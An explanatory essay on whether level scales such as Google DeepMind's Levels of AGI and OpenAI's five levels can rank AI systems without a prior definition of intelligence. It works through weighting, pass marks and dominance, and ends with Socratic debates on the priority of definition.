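# Can tiered benchmarks measure AI progress without a prior definition of intelligence?

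## What are levels of AI progress, and how is a system placed on one?

A tiered benchmark, or level scale, sorts artificial intelligence (AI) systems into ordered levels by what they can do. Two of the best-known scales come from AI companies. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published one in 2023 that runs from "Emerging" to "Superhuman". OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed in 2024 with one that runs from "Chatbots" to "Organizations". Both companies wanted a common way to describe how far AI has come. Critics object that such scales assume a view of intelligence that their makers never state.

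An ordinary benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. If two systems get the same thousand maths problems, counting the right answers compares them on those problems. A level scale is meant to rate the whole system. People usually want to know whether a system amounts to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks. Nobody has settled the exact meaning of AGI, which is much of the reason the scales exist.

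Levels form an ordinal scale, which gives an order but no distances. Similarly, a list of places in a race shows who finished ahead of whom, but not by how much. So a move from Level 1 to Level 2 need not equal a move from Level 3 to Level 4, and an average of levels has no clear meaning.

DeepMind's scale also relies on percentiles, which rank someone within a particular group. A typist at the 90th percentile of professional typists is faster than 90% of them. At the same speed, that typist would be at about the 99th percentile of all adults.

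People in this debate use "definition" in three senses. The first is a statement of what intelligence is. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter offered one in 2007, which *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) summarises as an agent's average performance across all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. Such a statement can be wrong, as a definition of "fish" is if it includes whales. The second is a stipulation, which fixes what a word will mean for a particular purpose. *From AGI to ASI* also does this when it uses "AGI" to mean a system at the human median on most cognitive tasks. A stipulation can be useful or clumsy, but hardly false. The third is an operational definition, which defines a term by the procedure for measuring it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) comes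 close to one by proposing to give people and AI systems the same tasks and record what percentage of the people each system outperforms. Critics who want intelligence defined before anyone ranks it mostly want the first kind of definition, but a scale can have a clear stipulation, and even a measurement procedure, without it.

### Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

The DeepMind scale is called Levels of AGI. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues set out the scale in *Position* (2024), which they first posted in November 2023, presented at a machine-learning conference the next year and revised in September 2025. They begin with nine earlier attempts to define AGI, and base most of their six principles on objections to those attempts.

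"Levels of AGI" argues that a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) should concern capabilities, not processes. Capabilities are easier to check, and they matter more for a machine's effects. The philosopher John Searle's "strong AI" is a machine that literally understands, and no accepted test for that exists. Mark Gubrud, who first used the term AGI in 1997, measured machines partly against the brain's complexity and speed, yet today's language models (programs that learn from text and produce it, such as ChatGPT) became useful without learning the way people do.

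Morris and colleagues also require both generality and performance. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the language models of mid-2023 were already AGI because they could handle so many topics and tasks. Morris and colleagues reply that breadth is not enough if the models' code and maths are not reliably correct.

Morris and colleagues say the tasks should be cognitive, meaning non-physical. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had proposed five tests for AGI, including cooking in an arbitrary kitchen, which takes a robot. Morris and colleagues grant that physical skill makes a system more general, but they do not require it. They do require metacognitive abilities, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. They would also judge a system by its potential, not its deployment. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically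 valuable work", and Morris and colleagues would count the ability to do that work even if the law kept the system from doing it. Their fifth principle is "ecological validity": the test tasks should resemble things people value in real life, even where such tasks are awkward to score automatically.

The remaining principle is to describe the path to AGI rather than a single endpoint, much as engineers describe driving automation in levels. This also lets rival definitions of AGI fit on one scale, at different levels. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were describing the "Emerging" level. Legg's own older definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, fits "Competent", and the definition in OpenAI's charter fits a higher level, "Exceptional". Some of the disagreement over whether AGI has arrived is between people who use the term for different levels.

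The scale is a grid. Its rows grade performance, meaning how well a system does a task compared with people. Its two columns separate narrow systems, which do one task or a clearly bounded set of tasks, from general systems, which do a wide range of non-physical tasks and can learn new ones.

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks |
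| 1: Emerging | equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from around 1970 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa; the best language models of 2023 on short essays and simple code | none yet |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly (a grammar checker), DALL-E 2 (an image generator) | none yet |
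| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (the board game Go) | none yet |
| 5: Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold (protein structures), Stockfish (chess) | none yet; such a system would be artificial superintelligence (ASI) |

The comparison group changes with the level. Level 1 compares a system with an unskilled human, Levels 2 to 4 with skilled adults, and Level 5 with all humans. "Skilled" means having the particular skill being tested, so for English writing the group is adults who are literate and fluent in English. The steps between Levels 2 and 4 are uneven. Out of 100 skilled translators, a system has to outperform 50 to be Competent, another 40 to be Expert, and nine more to be Exceptional. Because the scale is ordinal, it doesn't measure whether those nine are harder to outperform than the 40 before them.

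To place a general system, one would compare it on each cognitive task with the adults who can do that task, and record the share of them it beats. The system's level is the highest one it reaches on most of the tasks. Suppose there were ten tasks, and a system was Expert on two, Competent on three and Emerging on five. It is Competent or better on only half of the tasks, not most, so it stays at Level 1. Raising one Emerging task to Competent would lift it to Level 2, however badly it did on the other four. Raising the two Expert scores to Superhuman would not change its level.

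Nobody can yet carry out this procedure, because Morris and colleagues don't specify which tasks a system must be tested on or how many it must pass. Their scale is therefore a set of stipulations plus the outline of an operational definition. They call their own placements of systems approximate.

DALL-E 2 shows how approximate the placements are. Morris and colleagues rate it Expert because it makes better pictures than most people can draw. Under their own rule, they should compare it with skilled adults, presumably people who draw, and most people don't. They keep it below Level 4 because it sometimes gives hands the wrong number of fingers, and they add that it may only be Competent in ordinary use, since most users cannot write the instructions that produce its best results. These are sensible remarks about an image generator, but they are not percentiles. The chess ratings raise a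 similar doubt. Deep Blue, which beat the reigning world champion in a match in 1997, is at Level 4, while Stockfish is at Level 5, presumably because winning one match doesn't show that no human can beat the system.

The grid also doesn't rank systems overall. AlphaFold predicts the shape of proteins better than the world's top scientists but can do nothing else. The ChatGPT of 2023 did many things, most of them not very well. AlphaFold is in a higher row for performance, but ChatGPT is in the column for more general systems, so neither counts as more advanced.

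### Where chatbots stood in 2023, and where systems stand in 2026

In September 2023, Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2 at Level 1, "Emerging AGI". A system's overall level is the one it reaches on most tasks. These chatbots could write short essays and simple code at the Competent level, but they were still Emerging on most tasks, such as those involving mathematics or factual accuracy.

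The 2025 revision renamed Level 4, previously "Virtuoso", but still dates the verdict to September 2023, so the verdict is poor evidence about any later system. People still read it as current. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* cites the 2025 update to support the view, in early 2026, that AI was "emerging" and not yet "competent". Todd's own list of weaknesses supported that view better. It included any project longer than a couple of days, simple web navigation, and learning from experience over more than about a week. Part of the list soon became outdated. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2026 case in which AI translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

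Nobody seems to have officially placed the systems of 2026 on the scale. The closest is a remark in a report that Genewein and colleagues released in June 2026 and have since revised. They also work at Google DeepMind, and they include Legg and Allan Dafoe, who helped write the original levels. They equate AGI with the Competent level and describe current models as already superhuman in many respects "but not yet general enough". That implies Level 1, though they don't give a number. The revised text mentions an AI-built proof, published by OpenAI in September, about the forced Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, so "current" must extend at least into that month.

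A system capable of such a proof can share Level 1 with the ChatGPT of 2023, because a general system moves up a level only when its performance on most tasks does. Level 1 is therefore very wide, and a system can improve for years on the tasks it does best without leaving it.

The remark is also imprecise. Genewein and colleagues mean the median of today's humans, while the Competent level requires performance at the median of adults who have the skill. These two groups are nearly the same for everyday reading, but they differ greatly for translating Hungarian or proving theorems, because the median human can do neither. A system could therefore match the median human on most tasks and still fall short of the Competent level.

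In an interview summarised in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, Legg used a different scale, which runs from minimal AGI through full AGI to superintelligence. Minimal AGI means an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Legg gave even odds that it would arrive by 2028, which implies he thought it had not arrived yet, but he did not place any system on the six levels of 2023.

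*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of frameworks for judging claims about AGI, finds the DeepMind scale clear on several points but finds no fixed procedure for revising its levels. The choice of benchmarks and the certification of results also remain tied to the laboratory that wrote the scale. Outsiders can offer opinions on where a new model belongs, but it is hard to name one with the authority to decide.

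OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". When a journalist asked whether this was a formal declaration, he described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). He had earlier called it a "gray, fuzzy thing". These statements don't place Astra on DeepMind's scale or on OpenAI's own. OpenAI did, however, announce that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which concerns finding and exploiting unknown security holes without human direction, according to *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (International Business Times, 2026).

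Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* makes the bolder claim that AGI already exists. It uses "competent" for the bottom stage of the consultancy's own four-stage scale, which is based on whether software can teach itself, collaborate and build tools. This could easily be confused with DeepMind's Level 2, "Competent", which is defined by a percentile of skilled adults.

### OpenAI's five levels

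OpenAI's scale became public in July 2024, when Bloomberg reported on a company meeting. Level 1, Chatbots, is AI that can hold a conversation. Level 2, Reasoners, is AI that solves problems as well as a human. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, describes this as basic problem-solving at the level of someone with a doctorate but no tools. Level 3, Agents, is AI that acts on a user's behalf, for several days at a time according to Quartz. Level 4, Innovators, is AI that helps to invent things, and Level 5 is AI that does the work of an entire organization.

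According to Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI*, OpenAI's leaders told staff that its systems were at Level 1 and "on the cusp" of Level 2. That placement is now as outdated as DeepMind's. Later that month, OpenAI described the levels as "a work in progress" in a short public note, reproduced in Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2024). The reports from that summer include no tasks or pass mark for any of the five levels.

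Each of OpenAI's level names describes a kind of role. DeepMind's levels from Competent upward are all defined by the share of people a system outperforms, while OpenAI's levels each describe a different kind of thing. Conversation is a way of interacting, problem-solving is an ability, acting alone for days is a matter of independence, and an organization is usually many workers with a division of labour. It therefore makes little sense to treat the difference between a chatbot and an organization as a difference in the amount of one quality.

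OpenAI and DeepMind treat independence differently. OpenAI places agents at the third level of its capability scale. Morris and colleagues at DeepMind leave independence out of their performance scale and rate it on a separate autonomy scale from 0 to 5, where "AI as an Agent" is the highest level. More capable systems make more autonomy possible, but designers and users still choose how much to allow.

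David Manheim, a researcher on AI policy and risk, drew on the first reports to criticise OpenAI's levels. One of his complaints is that Bloomberg presented them as steps in human-level AI, but the upper levels look to him like superintelligence as the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes it. Bostrom distinguishes minds that are faster than ours, minds that are better, and large groups of minds whose joint performance is superior. An AI that replaces an organization would seem to belong in the last category. Manheim allows that OpenAI may only mean systems as good as human organizations, in which case this complaint would not apply.

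Manheim also makes a more fundamental objection. He argues that OpenAI's five descriptions are distinct applications or outcomes that AI might reach in various orders, not levels. Many people can act independently for days without being able to solve problems like someone with a doctorate, and many organizations run grocery stores or taxi fleets without employing anyone who can. Similarly, an AI system could do the work of an organization without ever inventing anything, or invent things but be unable to work alone for a week. Numbering the descriptions from 1 to 5 implies a known route through them, and Manheim doubts that OpenAI had one and suspects that the numbering was marketing.

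The list has done reasonably well as a forecast of what would come next. Models that reason at length before they answer came soon after the meeting, and by late 2026 Genewein and colleagues could point to AI doing long programming jobs and constructing new mathematical proofs. But Manheim's objection would hold even if every level arrived as forecast, because the order in which abilities arrive doesn't measure an amount of anything. Children usually get their adult teeth before their driving licences, but these aren't lower and higher amounts of the same thing.

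Even someone who accepted the order of the levels would have trouble placing a system on one, because "agent" has no standard definition, as *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) documents. OpenAI uses the word for systems that accomplish tasks independently on a user's behalf. Anthropic, a rival developer, uses it for language models that direct their own processes and tool use. A program that directs its own tool use but checks with its user every few minutes might meet one description but not the other. Most people come to the levels with a question about AGI, but the levels don't help answer it because, as Goldman noticed, AGI isn't on the list. OpenAI's charter defines AGI and its scale measures progress towards it, but the published levels don't connect the scale to that definition.

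### Finer grades of generality

DeepMind's table divides its rows fairly finely but has only two columns, narrow and general, so a fully self-driving car falls in the same column as a program that only plays Go. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) argue in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that generality comes "in degrees rather than as a binary property". They propose five grades of generality above a zero grade for systems that cannot do any task.

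An agent at G.1 masters one task, such as a single game, but cannot transfer the skill even to a closely related task. An agent at G.2 masters a family of similar tasks, such as board games. An agent at G.3 works across domains that require different abilities, such as linguistic, logical and creative ones. An agent at G.4 can work in most human cognitive domains, and one at G.5 can work in all of them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put AlphaGo at G.1 and a Waymo self-driving car at G.2. They put both ChatGPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they rated with its tools switched on, at G.3.

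The grades now distinguish the car from the Go program. They also help with regulation, which was Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's purpose, because problems with a specialised agent tend to stay in its own field, while a general agent can cause problems in several. The grades are less useful for chatbots. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet get the same grade for generality, and their differences appear on the framework's other scales, which cover autonomy, effect on the surroundings and the complexity of the goals an agent can pursue.

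Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's grades are less clear than DeepMind's grid about how well an agent must do a task before the task counts. Morris and colleagues tie breadth to a performance threshold, so a system can be broad at a low threshold and narrow at a high one, as the chatbots of 2023 were. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use "mastery" in the names of their grades, but they describe G.3 only in terms of operating successfully, and ChatGPT-3.5 hardly mastered its domains in the way AlphaGo mastered Go. The upper grades also require a count of domains. Counting chess and Go as one domain or two makes little difference to the total, but counting writing software, proving theorems and doing accounts as one domain or three could decide whether a system has reached the majority.

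## Why might levels depend on an account of intelligence?

A level compresses a system's results on many tasks into one word or number. Critics of level scales think nobody can do this without some view of what intelligence is, and that the makers of the scales don't supply one. Call this the presupposition argument. In its strong form, it says that levels need a definition of intelligence:

1. A level scale for general AI ranks systems by how intelligent they are.
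2. Nobody can rank things by a quality without a definition of that quality.
3. The makers of the scales give no definition of intelligence.
4. So the scales don't rank systems by intelligence.

The weak form asks only for an account of intelligence, meaning any view, stated or not, about which abilities count as intelligence and how much each counts:

1. A general system's level depends on its results across many different tasks.
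2. Those results give a level only once someone has chosen the tasks, decided how much each one counts and set a pass mark.
3. Anyone who makes these choices in order to rate general intelligence is taking a view about which abilities make it up and how much each matters.
4. So a system's level depends on an account of intelligence, even if nobody has written the account down.

If the strong form is right, we can't infer anything about how intelligent a system is from the label "Level 2". If only the weak form is right, we can infer something, but we need to know what choices went into the label.

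The most questionable premise in the strong form of the argument is that ranking requires a definition, since people seem to rank many things they can't define, such as jokes. The weak form doesn't use that premise. Its most debatable step is the inference that anyone who chooses tasks takes a view of intelligence. Someone could choose tasks because employers pay for them, and the resulting scale would need an account of what employers want rather than an account of intelligence.

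DeepMind's scale doesn't seem to be of that kind. Burnell and colleagues, three of whom helped write it, say it treats intelligence as a "continuous, multidimensional construct". A construct is an attribute that psychologists infer from test results because they can't observe it directly. So the scale does come with a partial account of intelligence, as something that has several dimensions and comes in degrees. The account leaves out what the dimensions are and how much each one counts.

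### Where the account comes in

Morris and colleagues acknowledge most of what is missing. In their section on testing, they ask which tasks make up generality, what proportion of them a system must master to reach a given level, and whether some tasks should be compulsory. They propose no benchmark, because they think the work is very complex and should involve people from many organisations and disciplines. But they say a benchmark should cover language, mathematics and logic, spatial reasoning, social intelligence, learning new skills and creativity, and they leave the list open to additions.

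"Levels of AGI" says that nobody could list every task a sufficiently general intelligence can do, so it proposes a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. If a system keeps passing most of them, the paper treats any undiscovered failures as "so specialized or atypical as to be practically irrelevant". But somebody has to judge which failures are atypical. Most of us would probably excuse a system that can't follow a knitting pattern but not one that can't remember last week's conversation, because people rely on memory every day and many never knit. That judgment depends on an account of intelligence, or at least of which abilities matter.

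The rule that a system must reach a level on "most" tasks still involves weighting, or deciding how much each ability counts, because counting every task equally gives more weight to domains with more tasks. With sixty mathematics tasks and five social ones, mathematics counts twelve times as much. Statisticians face the same problem with composite indicators, such as an index that combines a country's health, schooling and income into one number. Saisana and Tarantola (2002) list the selection of components and their weights among the steps that require judgement, and warn that both could be challenged politically. They suggest sensitivity analysis, which here would mean varying the weights and checking whether the ranking changes.

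The word "most" leaves the pass mark unclear. In the section on testing, Morris and colleagues hesitate to name a percentage. They mention 90% as an example, and expect the right figure to be very high but probably below 100%, since humans are uneven too and still count as generally intelligent. A system that is Competent on 55 tasks out of 100 would be at Level 2 if "most" means more than half, but at Level 1 if it means nearly all.

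The comparison group has already changed once. The 2023 levels from Competent to Exceptional compare a system with adults who have the skill being tested. Burnell and colleagues instead propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, because they want to sample widely but also test abilities that people usually develop through schooling. The change matters most for skills that few people in that sample have, such as proving theorems.

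A comparison with humans also depends on what tools the people may use. Morris and colleagues think the tools allowed may depend on the task, and would compare a self-driving car with a driver who has modern safety aids. Genewein and colleagues point out that better technology makes humans more capable, which raises the human threshold. At the extreme, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it for the answer. To rule this out, they imagine tens of thousands of experts working for ten years with the technology of 2010. That is a sensible fix, but it requires choosing a year. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes from problems like these that "human-level" has no well-defined reference point, because there is no standard set of tasks and no agreed way to combine abilities.

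Finally, if a task is compulsory, no amount of skill elsewhere makes up for failing it. Morris and colleagues call metacognitive abilities "key prerequisites" for generality when they set out their principles, but their section on testing leaves open whether a system must always pass metacognitive tasks. They do argue that a general system must be able to learn new skills, because nobody can prepare it in advance for every possible use, and this is about as close as they come to a theory of general intelligence.

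### Two invented systems

Suppose that testers set ten tasks in each of four domains, and that a system passes a task if it does at least as well as the median skilled adult. Two systems get these results:

| Domain | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 5 |
| Mathematics | 9 | 5 |
| Perception | 3 | 7 |
| Learning | 2 | 7 |
| Total out of 40 | 22 (55%) | 24 (60%) |

With equal weights, B leads by 60% to 55%. If language and mathematics instead count for 0.4 each, and perception and learning for 0.1 each, A's score becomes 0.4 × 80% + 0.4 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% + 0.1 × 20% = 73%, and B's becomes 54%. Changing only the weights puts A well ahead.

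Less lopsided weights can also reverse the order. Let *w* be the combined weight of language and mathematics, split equally between them, with the rest split equally between perception and learning. A then scores 25% + 60% × *w*, and B scores 70% − 20% × *w*. They tie when *w* is 0.5625. Weighting all four abilities equally makes *w* 0.5, so moving about six percentage points of weight from perception and learning to language and mathematics would erase B's lead.

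The levels are just as sensitive to the weights. If the pass mark is more than half of the tasks, both systems are Competent under equal weights. If it is 60%, only B is Competent under equal weights, and only A is under the other weights. If it is 90%, neither is. The result under equal weights also depends on how the testers divide the domains. Suppose they split perception into vision and hearing, with ten tasks each, and both systems do as well on each half as they did on perception as a whole. A now passes 25 tasks out of 50, which is not more than half, so it drops to Level 1.

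A compulsory test would affect A even more. Suppose the testers require a system to pass at least five of the ten learning tasks before it can count as Competent. B passes seven, so the rule doesn't affect it. A passes two, so it would stay at Level 1 whatever the weights are, even if it got full marks in language, mathematics and perception, for a total of 32 out of 40.

Someone who thinks of intelligence mainly as the knowledge and reasoning that schools examine will probably prefer the weights that favour A, while someone who thinks of it as the ability to learn unfamiliar things will want the compulsory test. Even if they argued only about percentages, they would still be disagreeing about intelligence.

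But some comparisons hold under any choice of weights. Suppose a third system, C, passes 9, 9, 7 and 8 tasks in the four domains. It does at least as well as both A and B in every domain, which is called dominance. C's overall lead over A is the weighted sum of its leads in each domain. None of the leads or weights is negative, so the sum can't be negative, and the same is true of its lead over B. Pass marks and compulsory tests can't put C at a lower level than A or B either, as long as doing better in a domain never counts against a system.

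Dominance is a serious limit on the presupposition argument. People with very different views of intelligence can agree, without defining it, that C is at least as intelligent as A as far as these four domains go. But the ranking still depends on which domains are listed. If the testers added social understanding, and A passed six of those tasks while C passed four, the weights could matter again. The table also counts tasks by domain, so although A and C both pass nine mathematics tasks, they may fail different ones. Someone who cared a great deal about the one that C fails could still put A ahead, unless C did at least as well as A on every task.

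Dominance also doesn't determine C's level. C passes 33 of the 40 tasks, or 82.5%, so it is Competent if the pass mark is a majority but not if it is 90%.

Dominance is most likely between an old system and a much better successor. It is less likely between rivals with jagged profiles, meaning that each is strong on some tasks and weak on others that seem similar. Burnell and colleagues avoid part of the problem by reporting a profile across ten mental faculties instead of a single score, so readers can look for dominance themselves. But they still have to combine several tasks into a score for each faculty, and they leave the method open. They also avoid weighing the faculties against each other, but only by making all ten compulsory, since they say that a system that lags behind humans in any of them can't match the generality of human intelligence.

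### From a common language to value choices

In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) raise a related objection to DeepMind's levels. They note that the scale starts with a modest aim, to provide a "common language to compare models, assess risks, and measure progress". They call this approach deflationary because it offers shared vocabulary without claiming to say what intelligence really is. But they argue that DeepMind's researchers then make choices that depend on their own values.

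One of these choices is to leave out physical tasks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call this choice unexplained, and find it odd in a scale meant to be measurable, since physical tasks seem no harder to measure than mental ones. "Unexplained" is a little unfair, because Morris and colleagues do mention that robots lag behind other AI. But that lag is a fact about the technology of the time and doesn't show whether cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen takes general intelligence, so most of the objection stands.

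Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also see a conflict between wanting a measurable scale and following the principle of "ecological validity", which allows tasks that are hard to score. Paid work would be an attractive standard if ease of measurement were the only concern, because it comes with prices. Morris and colleagues reject a purely economic standard because they think other things matter too. Their view seems right, but it is a judgement about what is worth doing.

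The common language also serves three purposes, and the best scale for one may not be the best for another. Hacking, for example, might count for more on a scale for assessing risk than on one for measuring progress. Even people who agree to measure risk would have to decide which risks matter most. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues contrast human extinction with the harm that AI is already doing. They also find an aim that Morris and colleagues don't state at the start. In a rival test proposed by the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, an AI has to turn $100,000 into $1 million within months. Morris and colleagues object partly because this could introduce "alignment risks", roughly the risk that a system will pursue a goal in ways its makers didn't want. That is a good reason not to run the test, but it has little to do with whether a system that passed would be intelligent.

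Blili-Hamelin and colleagues trace these choices to the concept of intelligence, which they say is "thick", philosophers' term for a concept that both describes and evaluates. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* gives the example of calling Jane courageous, which praises her and also describes her as willing to face risk. Calling her good, which is a "thin" concept, praises her but describes very little about her. If intelligence is thick, then calling an ability intelligent partly means that it is worth having, so people who value different abilities will count different ones as intelligent. The neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield, for example, sees generality in finding one's way around a neighbourhood, bringing up children and managing household money more than in grandmaster chess.

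One solution might be to keep the description and drop the praise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains that philosophers disagree about whether this is possible. Some point to words like "lewd". Someone can accept that an act is an overt sexual display without condemning it, which suggests that the description can be separated from the condemnation. But John McDowell argued that an outsider who didn't understand what a community cares about couldn't predict which new cases its members would apply such a word to.

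Testers who maintain a living benchmark have to keep deciding whether new tasks belong in it. If describing something as intelligent can be separated from valuing it, they could write a descriptive rule once and follow it. But if McDowell is right that some concepts don't allow this separation, and intelligence is one of them, no such rule will keep matching what people mean by "intelligent". The testers would then have to judge each new task using an understanding of what people value about intelligence.

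The weak form of the presupposition argument, however, doesn't depend on intelligence being a thick concept. "Large" is almost purely descriptive, but ranking animals by size still requires choosing a measure, because a giraffe is taller than an elephant but weighs less. Thickness would explain why people disagree so strongly about intelligence, but we would have to choose a measure even if the concept weren't thick.

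Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think people should state the values in AI scales and argue about them openly, rather than keep them out. In a later paper, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and a larger group of colleagues warn against presenting goals as purely technical when they involve political or ethical choices. They also warn that a shared word like "AGI" can give a false impression of agreement. They credit Morris and colleagues with avoiding this second mistake, because their 2023 paper openly calls for people to examine their disagreements about AGI.

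### One claim under five definitions

J. E. Aguilera Briones's *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* shows how much can depend on a definition. It tests the claim that current AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Aguilera Briones assembled this claim from arguments that were common between 2023 and 2025 and checked it against five families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025.

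| Family of definition | What it counts | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | doing tasks better than people | yes, if the chosen tasks are broad enough and the results hold up |
| Economic | ability to replace human work | undecided without evidence about replacing workers |
| Capability levels, such as DeepMind's | performance and breadth | no, the systems are only "Emerging" |
| Psychometric | matching a well-educated adult across all the main mental abilities | no, their long-term memory is too weak |
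| Skill acquisition | learning unfamiliar kinds of task efficiently | no, the best 2025 competition entry solved 24% of puzzles that people find easy |

A sixth position, which rejects the idea of a single shared definition, gives no verdict at all.

Performance and psychometric definitions can both compare AI with a "well-educated adult" and still give different results. Under a performance definition, a system has to beat that adult on the chosen tasks. Under a psychometric definition, it has to match the adult in every main area of ability, so one serious weakness is enough to fail. A claim that a system has reached the level of a well-educated adult therefore sounds stronger than it is when it rests on the easier performance test.

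Some of the verdicts are also out of date. The 24% is a score on ARC-AGI-2, and later systems have scored well above it. Their scores at least reopen the question for the skill-acquisition family. They also show that new evidence can reduce disagreement even when the definitions still differ, since a system that was good enough at everything would meet all five.

A single author wrote the test claim, chose and grouped the definitions, and did all the scoring. Aguilera Briones acknowledges this and says that nobody has yet checked whether independent raters would reach the same results. The main finding doesn't depend much on the scoring, though, because a test that requires strength on all tasks and one that requires it only on selected tasks are bound to give different results for a system that is strong on some tasks and weak on others. The economic definition isn't really an account of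 intelligence, since a machine can replace a worker because it is cheap, so the finding only partly supports the presupposition argument.

Aguilera Briones also rates the definitions themselves as low, partial or high on five criteria, such as how easily someone could turn them into a test, but declines to add up the ratings. Some definitions can be compared without a total. The economic definition rates at least as high as the performance definition on every criterion, so it does at least as well overall under any weighting. But DeepMind's levels are clearer than the psychometric definition about whether a system must act on its own, and less clear about the test and the comparison group. Ranking those two overall requires deciding how much each criterion matters, so the problem of weights can arise even when comparing definitions of AGI.

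### Levels as a convention

Morris and colleagues could accept most of these criticisms and still defend their scale as a convention, which can be useful without being a theory. Many countries let people vote at 18. A parliament can choose that age without defining maturity, and can change it later without discovering anything new about maturity. Levels of AI could work the same way, by making sure that two people who say "Competent" mean the same thing.

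This reply has considerable support. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues allow that people can adopt a standard to compare systems consistently without thinking it is the only "real" one. Morris and colleagues clearly expect to revise theirs, as their living benchmark shows. They also allow that research into how AI systems work internally may one day matter for definitions of AGI, although for now they judge systems only by what the systems can do. Genewein and colleagues defend rough descriptions on similar grounds. They think AGI and superintelligence are far enough apart that people can discuss the path between them without defining exact borders. They do rely on a formal definition of intelligence to justify this, but they say they don't apply it literally.

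If the reply works, it defeats the strong form of the presupposition argument, at least as an objection to using levels, but it does much less against the weak form. A parliament that sets the voting age at 18 assumes that maturity increases with age, even if it hasn't defined maturity. Similarly, people who agree to test learning and leave out cooking have taken a view about which abilities matter. That view is an account of intelligence in the weak sense, even if it is rough and provisional.

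The DeepMind scale is also an unfinished convention because it doesn't specify the tasks or the pass mark. Until someone does, people can agree on the word "Competent" and still disagree about which systems it applies to. Officials would likewise disagree about whom to register if a law let people vote at "a fairly high age."

How much this matters depends on what people want the levels for. Aguilera Briones notes that a definition meant only to give people a shared vocabulary can be vaguer than one meant to settle whether AGI has arrived. The label "Emerging", for example, is probably clear enough for a conversation about chatbots but would be too vague to base a law on.

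Revising a convention also makes results harder to compare. When a harder version of ARC-AGI replaced the first, scores on the two were not directly comparable. A living benchmark would have the same problem every time testers added tasks, and a system could fall from Level 2 to Level 1 without getting any worse. Dating the levels would help, for example by reporting that a system reached "Level 2 on the 2026 tasks".

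A convention may also become hard to revise once people rely on it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens, who argued that people come to take measures for granted as organisations build their work around them. University rankings are a familiar example.

OpenAI and Microsoft had a more direct reason to care about a threshold for AGI. Under terms they announced in October 2025, some of Microsoft's exclusive rights lasted until AGI was reached. OpenAI would declare this, and a panel of independent experts would check the declaration. In April 2026, the companies changed the terms again, so the remaining payments no longer depended on technological milestones. According to Aguilera Briones, the public documents contain no explanation for the change.

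## Can intelligence be recognised and ranked without a definition?

The strong form of the presupposition argument depends on the premise that nobody can rank things by a quality without defining it. Philosophers have debated a similar premise for more than two thousand years. In several of Plato's dialogues, Socrates seems to believe that nobody can know whether something is beautiful, holy or just without knowing what beauty, holiness or justice is. Scholars call this principle the priority of definition. If it holds for intelligence, nobody can know that one AI system is more intelligent than another until someone defines intelligence.

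### Socrates and the "Socratic fallacy"

In Plato's *Hippias Major*, Socrates recalls praising some things in speeches as beautiful and criticising others as ugly. Someone then asked how he could tell the difference if he couldn't say what beauty is, and he had no good reply. In the *Meno*, he says he can't know whether virtue is teachable because he doesn't know what virtue is, just as someone who had no idea who Meno was couldn't know whether Meno was handsome or rich.

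In 1966 the philosopher Peter Geach accused Plato's Socrates of a fallacy. Wolfsdorf, in *The Socratic Fallacy and the Epistemological Priority of Definitional Knowledge*, quotes the two propositions that Geach attributed to him. In plainer words, they are:

- (A) You can't know that you are applying a word correctly unless you can give a general criterion for it.
- (B) Giving examples of things the word applies to is no use for finding out what it means.

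If we need a definition to identify examples, but can't use examples to find the definition, we can arrive at neither. Geach thought the first assumption was wrong. We "know heaps of things", he wrote, without being able to define the words we use to express them, and a set of examples can be more useful than a definition.

But Geach's condition was that people already agree on a criterion or broadly agree on the examples. They can then look for a criterion that fits the examples, or check whether the criterion covers a given example. If they agree on neither, they can't tell whether they mean the same thing by the word, and Geach thought they would make progress only by luck.

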